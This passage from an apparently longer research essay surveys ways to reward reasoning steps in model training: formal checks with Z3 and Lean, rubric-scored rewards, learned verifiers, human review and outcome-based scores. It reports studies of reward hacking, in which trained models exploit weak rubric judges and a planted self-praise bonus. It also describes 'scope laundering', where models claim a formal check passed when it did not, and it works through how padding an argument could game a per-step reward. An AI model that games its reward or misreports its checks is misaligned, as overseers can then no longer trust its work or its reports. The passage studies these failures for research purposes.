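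The strict labels were also hard to apply. Two annotators agreed on 81.0% of cases, a kappa of 0.627 (where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Most disagreements were about whether a claim was entailed or neutral, and a logician settled them. Some of the resulting labels are debatable. One contract covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed", but the strict label for the claim that this may include spoken information is "neutral". Many readers would say the plain meaning of the contract entails that claim. People trained in logic can agree on the definition of entailment and still disagree about which assumptions are part of the language.

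Wang and colleagues then had five models label the examples directly, and had the same models translate them into logic for Z3 to decide. The table shows the two most common kinds of error as percentages of all examples, along with the share of translations that never ran properly:

| Model | Neutral called entailed: direct | With Z3 | Entailed called neutral: direct | With Z3 | Unusable translations |
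|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.4 | 8.2 | 6.5 | 18.1 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.3 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.1 | 1.1 | 9.8 | 21.5 | 23.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.9 | 12.6 | 1.3 | 14.9 | 15.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.4 | 11.3 | 4.2 | 27.3 | 28.7 |

Z3 seldom accepted a claim that needed an extra assumption, and did so less often than any model labelling directly. But it also missed more claims that were entailed, usually because the translation had left something out. Part of the difference in wrongly accepted claims arises because a translation that doesn't run can't produce a false verdict of entailment. For GPT-OSS-120B, Z3 would still have made fewer of these errors even if every unusable translation had produced one. Claude's figures are harder to interpret because its errors with Z3 add up to 12% when listed by type, but its reported accuracy of 74.5% implies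 an error rate of 25.5%. Claude was still the only model that was more accurate with Z3 than when labelling directly.

The researchers also asked each model to work out the answer from the formulas itself, as if running the solver. All five models were more accurate this way than Z3, and GPT-OSS-120B was also slightly more cautious. But the models often reported "entailed" or "contradicted" as the outcome of the formal check when Z3, given the same formulas, returned "neutral". Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering", and it means that a model's claim to have passed a formal check can't replace running the check. It occurred in 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B and up to 52.5% for Qwen, or 28.6% without the invalid inputs.

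Using Lean instead of Z3 would not remove the main difficulty. Lean can express more than the part of logic that Z3 handles automatically, and a different language might reduce the coding errors. But if a contract does not state the purpose of a disclosure, the text could be true and the claim false, so no sound system can prove the claim from that text. Wang and colleagues likewise conclude that the core problem is capturing the assumptions, not the choice of formal language.

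### How much legal and medical reasoning passes?

In *VeriCoT*, Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025) let a language model supply the missing premises and measured how much reasoning then passed a formal check. Their VeriCoT system translates each reasoning step into logic, and Z3 tests whether it follows from what came before. If it doesn't, a model looks for supporting premises in the source document or in common sense, and Z3 tests the step again.

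In one example, the reasoning states that Charlie, who was born in 2005, is at most 18 in 2023. VeriCoT adds the common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth, and the step passes. The paper claims that "at most 15" would contradict that premise, but it would only be unsupported, since a person who is at most 15 is also at most 18. The same confusion between unproved and false affected several of the training experiments.

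Feng and colleagues tried the system on tax-law cases, biomedical questions and ProofWriter's logic problems, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet doing the reasoning and the translation. The figures are percentages:

| | Tax law | Biomedical | Logic problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning verified in full | 15.2 | 25.3 | 45.2 |
| Verified without supplying premises | 0.6 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Verified after the model revised its reasoning | 23–25 | 33–37 | 60–61 |
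| Right answers overall | 80.0 | 81.4 | 75.8 |
| Right answers among verified reasoning | 87.0 | 84.3 | 94.1 |

As the second row shows, almost no legal or biomedical reasoning passed without supplied premises. Even with them, about 85% of the legal reasoning failed, although 80% of the answers were right. The most common reason for failure was that the system could not find premises to support a step. Verification was a good sign that an answer was right for logic problems, but only a slight one for biomedical questions.

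These results come from a 2024 model, and current models would probably translate more of the steps. The logic problems suggest there was room to improve, because they state all their facts and rules, and a perfect translator should have verified far more than 45% of the reasoning. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the failure in law and medicine is due to the translator rather than the subjects.

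Translating arguments into logic more accurately would not make the supplied premises true. Feng and colleagues note that VeriCoT might supply "the sky is purple" as a premise that an argument needs, which would make the argument valid. They use a language model to screen for such premises, and it rated 83.9% of the common-sense premises in the tax cases acceptable. They state that the system cannot guarantee that either the premises or the original reasoning is correct.

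They also used the verdicts in training. A 7-billion-parameter model first learned from verified reasoning, then from pairs in which one piece of reasoning had passed and the other had failed. The second stage raised the share of verified reasoning from 22.9% to 26.8% on biomedical questions and from 23.2% to 27.8% on logic problems. The accuracy of its answers barely changed, going from 79.7% to 79.4% on the biomedical questions and from 51.1% to 51.8% on the logic problems.

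### Could a formal check confirm the meaning?

Even when the premises are settled, the Lean theorem may not mean what the manager meant. Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, think that no formal check can fully settle whether it does. They write that automatic proof that a sentence and a formula are equivalent "appears impossible even in principle", because natural language and its intended meaning are inherently informal. A proof of equivalence needs two formal statements, and the manager's sentence is not one. Translating it first raises the same question about that translation.

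Unlimited computing power would not remove this obstacle, because one side of the comparison has no exact definition. The theorem by Bastounis and colleagues, by contrast, concerns mathematical texts and rests on the limits of computation. Mensfelt and colleagues word their argument cautiously, and it is not a proof, but it is hard to see how a checker could get around it.

They suggest that developers separate the standard for a translation, which is that it preserves the aspects of meaning that matter for the task, from a test that a computer can run as a stand-in. In one of their examples, a system translates a story about a couple choosing between opera and football into a program. There are only four combinations of choices, so a test can compare the payoffs for all four with the known ones. The manager could similarly answer a few test cases, such as what the bank should do if only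 30% of the income stays, and compare the answers with what the theorem implies. Agreement would be good evidence, though a new case could still expose a difference.

Formalising an argument can still be useful when the check proves little about the world. The Lean version of the branch argument put `h₃` and `h₄` next to each other, which makes it easier to notice that one assumes the bank loses all the income and the other that most customers stay. It also made an unspoken policy explicit as `h₅`, which the directors can reject. Feng and colleagues argue that VeriCoT lets users concentrate on judging hidden premises because they no longer have to find them. Ryu and colleagues offer some evidence that models benefit as well. On a test of legal arguments, a small model scored 58.5 after it had practised listing premises, compared with 47.2 without practice. Practice on an older collection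 of reconstructed arguments gave 56.1, so most of the gain did not depend on Ryu and colleagues' own data.

To keep the work manageable for lawyers, Wang and colleagues suggest using a solver to find the smallest set of assumptions that would change a verdict from "neutral" to "entailed" or "contradicted". The lawyer would then rule only on those. Mensfelt and colleagues similarly favour systems that ask users about ambiguous terms and implicit assumptions during translation. For the branch, such a system might ask whether any saving, however small, is enough reason to close it.

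This helps only if the listed premises are the ones the argument needs. Ryu and colleagues point out that the same argument can have several faithful reconstructions, and they found in tests that a valid reconstruction can be badly unfaithful. Both the earlier and the new versions of their system produced only valid reconstructions, but when a language model compared them for faithfulness to the original text, it preferred the earlier version in 21.4% of the cases that weren't ties.

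## What can reward the steps that Lean cannot check?

Of the four steps in the bank manager's argument, only the subtraction is ready for Lean as it stands. A reward for the others has to come from somewhere else, and the main candidates measure different things:

| Source of the reward | What it measures | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric scored by a model | Whether an answer meets a written list of criteria | The answer fits the wording but not the purpose, or the list omits something important |
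| Learned verifier | Whether a trained model finds faults in the text | It misses real faults or invents them |
| Human review | What people who know the subject think | Experts are scarce and disagree |
| Later results | What actually happened | Results come late and depend partly on luck |

### Rubrics

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a model on medical and science questions that have no simple answer to check. For each question, a language model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria for a good response. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the responses. In one version the reward is the weighted share of criteria that a response meets:

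$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here c is 1 if the response meets a criterion and 0 if not. The weight w is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake. A rubric for the branch argument might be:

| Criterion | Weight | Does the manager's argument meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Separates costs that stop from costs that continue | 1.0 | no |
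| Estimates how much income the bank keeps | 1.0 | no |
| Gives evidence for the forecast about customers | 0.7 | no |
| Avoids arithmetic mistakes | 0.9 | yes |

The argument scores 0.9 out of 3.6, or 0.25. A revision that addressed costs and income but still gave no evidence would score 0.81. The rubric therefore rewards improvements that Lean cannot detect, although it scores the whole answer rather than each step.

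In a second version, the judge reads the criteria and gives one overall grade. Gunjal and colleagues compared this with other rewards on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations that physicians wrote grading criteria for:

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall grade, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Overall grade by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
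| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Rubrics helped, but reference answers also raised the score by almost eight points without any rubric. The manager's question, however, has no reference answer. HealthBench also favours training with rubrics because it uses them for grading. The gain on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, was smaller, at up to 7% relative to the grade without a rubric.

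### How models exploit a rubric

GPT-4o-mini is a weak judge. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained one copy of a model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 updates, they asked three leading models whether the trained model deserved credit for the criteria it had just started to receive credit for. On medical questions, all three rejected 39% of GPT-4o-mini's new credits early in training and 65% by the end. For GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

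Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They gave credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, for points the answer never stated, or for text that was only roughly on topic. For example, the sentence "some costs may continue after the closure" could earn credit for the first criterion in the branch rubric even though it doesn't separate any costs.

The better judge solved only part of the problem. The three leading models preferred the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the untrained one on 85.8% of prompts when they graded by the rubric, but they preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without the rubric. Training had made the answers more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much longer.

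Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known flaws in a judge to see how models would respond. In one run, the judge gave a bonus to answers that contained self-praise. The model's HealthBench score fell from 42.8 to 36.1, while the same training without the bonus raised it to 47.4. In two of the eight set-ups, the model never learned to exploit the bonus. Models learned to exploit it soonest when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers.

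Developers have started to build defences. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the criteria the model trains against keep changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes repairing faulty rubrics before training begins. Both methods still need a reliable judge.

### Learned verifiers

A verifier can also learn to find faults without a list for each question. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians score model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall with minor gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). They then rewarded a verifier for predicting those scores.

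The verifier could earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score for an invented reason. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to judge whether the faults in the verifier's report were real, and multiplied the verifier's reward by that model's score. The average quality of the reports, as scored by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

The verifier then supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs. That model must also assess its own work, and its reward is 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. If the self-assessment describes only real faults, the rewards are:

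| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The system earns a higher reward for admitting a fault than for hiding it, and a still higher one for repairing it. According to human experts, the finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, using a great deal of computation per problem.

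Models produced all the labels in the last two rounds of training. A proof counted as correct if repeated checks found no confirmed fault in it. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but proofs with a type of fault that the verifier always misses would be labeled correct in the next round's data.

General-purpose models have also become good at this work. In tests by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86.0 on Hard2Verify and 85.4 on IMO-GradingBench with only a prompt, well above the scores of their own small checker trained on Lean's labels. The method in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reduces false alarms by rewriting a prose proof as self-contained blocks and checking each one separately. With eight runs per proof, it wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps than the baseline.

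### Step checking outside mathematics

Process reward models are harder to train outside mathematics because fewer steps have an agreed label. General language models can judge the steps instead. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to 100 GPQA science questions. The system rewrites an answer as a chain of steps, each resting on a citation, a calculation or the question itself. Language models judge every step, and the system either certifies the answer or declines to.

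In the strongest set-up, it certified 35% of attempts, and 87.6% of the certified answers were right. Without checking, 56.3% of first answers were right. But sampling eight answers and keeping only the questions on which they agreed most gave 82.9% accuracy at the same coverage, for about the same number of output tokens. With so few questions, the difference between 87.6% and 82.9% could easily be chance.

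The certificates were also weaker evidence of sound reasoning than of correct answers. In 25 of the 105 certified cases, the answer was right but an outside model rejected the argument. Refusals are hard to interpret too, because 112 of the 300 attempts ended in execution errors.

When a step failed, the system could sometimes get it to pass by recording an extra convention as a premise. Among certified chains, 52 of the 54 without added premises reached the right answer, compared with 40 of the 51 with them. The two groups contain different questions, so the added premises may not have caused the difference, but the pattern fits the earlier warning that a suitable premise can make any argument pass.

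### People and later results

Human review is the obvious way to check premises and aims, but it provides few labels, and even trained annotators disagree, as they did in the contract study by Wang and colleagues.

One way to use less expert time is to turn a small sample of expert judgements into a rubric. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026), from the investment firm Vanguard, describes doing this for a model that rewrites users' questions before a document search. Experts grade about 100 rewrites and explain their grades. The researchers turn the explanations into four criteria, then check how a model applies them by comparing its grades with expert grades they held back. The reward combines the rubric score with an automatic score for whether the search found the answer.

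GRPO learns only from groups whose scores differ. The combined reward raised the share of such groups to 44%, from 6.5% with a simple hit-or-miss reward. Two standard measures of search quality rose by up to 6% and 6.7%. The training questions were general ones from a public dataset, so the experiment does not show how well the method works on financial documents.

Later results avoid the judge altogether. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that most customers will move to another branch. Once the bank has closed the branch and counted, the model could receive

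$$r = 1-(p-o)^2,$$

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if most customers moved and 0 if they did not. The model gets 0.91 if they moved and 0.51 if they did not. If its real belief is 70%, it expects an average of 0.79 by saying so and only 0.70 by claiming certainty. The rule therefore rewards honest probabilities.

This reward can be slow, since the result may take a year to arrive. One result is also weak evidence of whether a 70% forecast was good, so training needs many similar cases. If the bank keeps the branch open, nobody learns whether the forecast was right. The reward also covers only the forecast, which may come true for reasons that aren't in the argument, much as the face-mask solution reached the right number.

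### Dividing the work

Each method has different weaknesses, so a system can send each part of an argument to the method that suits it. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach. One model lists the facts, assumptions and constraints in a problem without seeing the solution, so that it cannot invent premises to fit the solution. Another translates the solution into typed steps, but it also adds assumptions that the solution makes, so the protection against invented premises is only partial. A program runs the calculations it can and checks that no step relies on a later one, while a language model judges assumptions and deductions. If a step fails, the model that wrote the solution gets a report and tries again.

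How much the program could check depended heavily on the subject:

| Task | Calculations checked by program | Constraints checked by program |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 mathematics | 80.7% | 10.8% |
| Planning a robot's route | 62–71% | 36–43% |
| Family relationships in short stories | 2.8% | 0.8% |

The language model checked the rest. On school word problems from ProcessBench, the whole system accepted 9.7% of flawed solutions and rejected 11.4% of sound ones. But word problems suit the program, and the paper reports no error rates for the stories, where the system relies almost entirely on the language model.

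Zhong and colleagues also replaced the program's calculation and constraint checks with language-model judgements, and accuracy fell modestly. It fell from 90.0% to 83.3% on AIME (two problems out of 30), from 82% to 77% on the largest robot-planning tasks, and from 69.4% to 67.9% on the stories.

VeryTrace leaves deductions to a language model, while *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) sends them to an automatic prover. A model proposes a chain of steps and an answer of true, false or uncertain. The prover checks each step and may change the answer only if the model answered "uncertain". On four sets of logic problems, it changed 378 answers, 326 of them to the right one. Of the 52 wrong changes, 41 came from translated premises that contradicted each other, from which a prover can prove anything. On the hard ProverQA problems, accuracy rose from 65.0% to 78.8%.

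Documents can supply some premises, but a system has to find the right documents. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) counts the errors a model made when checking claims against documents. With full document collections, at least 68 errors involved evidence the model never received, and 20 were wrong verdicts on complete evidence. With selected documents, the counts were 2 and 56. Better search would therefore remove many errors, even if the model judged evidence no better than before.

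*Evergreen* (2026) describes checking claims about data by having a language model judge each record and a program do the counting. A bank could use this design to test whether most customers of an earlier branch had moved to another one. A model would read each customer's file, and a program would compute the share who had moved.

Basing a checker on Lean does not remove false alarms either. When experts reviewed 137 prose proofs that users had checked with one such system, *LeanSide* (2026), they judged 56 fully correct. The system had marked 11 of these as wrong and another 4 as incomplete. Used as a reward, its verdicts would have withheld credit from about a quarter of the correct proofs.

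### What a mixed reward encourages

A mixed reward can work well in training. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes an experiment that checked answers to closed problems and used rubrics for open questions. The combination did better than either reward alone. However, each question in that experiment was either closed or open. When a single argument contains both checkable and uncheckable steps, the model can change the proportion of each.

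Suppose Lean verifies only the subtraction in the branch argument, and the reward is the average score per step. The model could leave out the forecast, or add four trivial sums:

| Treatment of steps Lean cannot check | Original argument | Forecast left out | Four sums added |
|---|---|---|---|
| They score 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| They do not count | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A judge gives each one 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

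Under the first and third rules, GRPO would favour the padded argument over the original, even though the sums contribute nothing. Under the second, the forecast would not affect the reward. If the model labels which steps are checkable, it could also keep a bad deduction from being checked by labelling it a forecast.

These are calculations about incentives, not experimental results. The nearest evidence comes from the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined. About 90% of the rubric weight went to criteria for the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% went to criteria that require checking for errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose by 14.9 percentage points, while the share of the other criteria that it met fell by 2.0 points. This is a correlation, and a model judged both kinds of criteria, but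 it fits the prediction that effort goes to whatever is rewarded.

Canoğlu and Qara's prover rejected only 2.8% of steps that applied the basic rule "if A then B; A; so B", but between 21.5% and 28.7% of steps that compressed several inferences or restated something in other words. They did not train on these verdicts. If they had, the model would probably have learned to write more small, mechanical steps. That might make arguments easier to check, but it would also discourage the paraphrasing that connects a contract or a customer's complaint to a general rule.

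A developer can reduce these incentives by deciding in advance which questions an argument must answer. For the branch, these might include how much income stays and how large a saving would justify closure. Let F be the share of formal steps that pass and P a judge's average score on the fixed questions. If the reward is F × P, leaving out the forecast lowers P, and extra sums cannot raise F above 1. Once every formal step passes, though, further training can increase the reward only by raising the judge's scores.

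### Will formal training improve judgement elsewhere?

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues hope to extend their method beyond mathematics, to arguments that a machine can check only in part. This might work because a formal checker rejects any step that lacks a necessary premise, and a model that has practised stating exactly what each step depends on might do the same for a business plan. The habit would be valuable, since Gupta and colleagues' judges recorded hidden premises more often than any other fault, at 44% of classified issues, compared with 11% for arithmetic. LogicReward's gains on common-sense questions and FoVer's gains with Llama give some support to the idea that such habits transfer.

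FoVer's gains with Qwen on the tasks furthest from its training were not statistically significant. The benefits of formal training are also likely to be limited because its problems supply their premises, so the model practises deriving conclusions from them but never has to decide whether to believe them. In the branch argument, it might learn to notice that the manager has assumed all the costs will stop, and still be no better at estimating how many customers will leave. It seems plausible to me that formal training would help a model notice missing premises, but not that it would help the model judge whether they are true.

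In a fair test, researchers would train two copies of one model on the same problems in the same format, rewarding one for valid steps and the other for answers alone. Both copies would then review business, legal and medical arguments in which experts had planted faults, including invalid inferences, missing premises and claims that an attached document contradicts. They would also make forecasts, which the researchers would score once the results were known. If formal training builds general rigour, the first copy should do better on all of these tasks. If it improves only deduction, the advantage should shrink or vanish in spotting false claims and making forecasts. The test would also need many sound arguments, because a model that objects to everything would find every planted fault.
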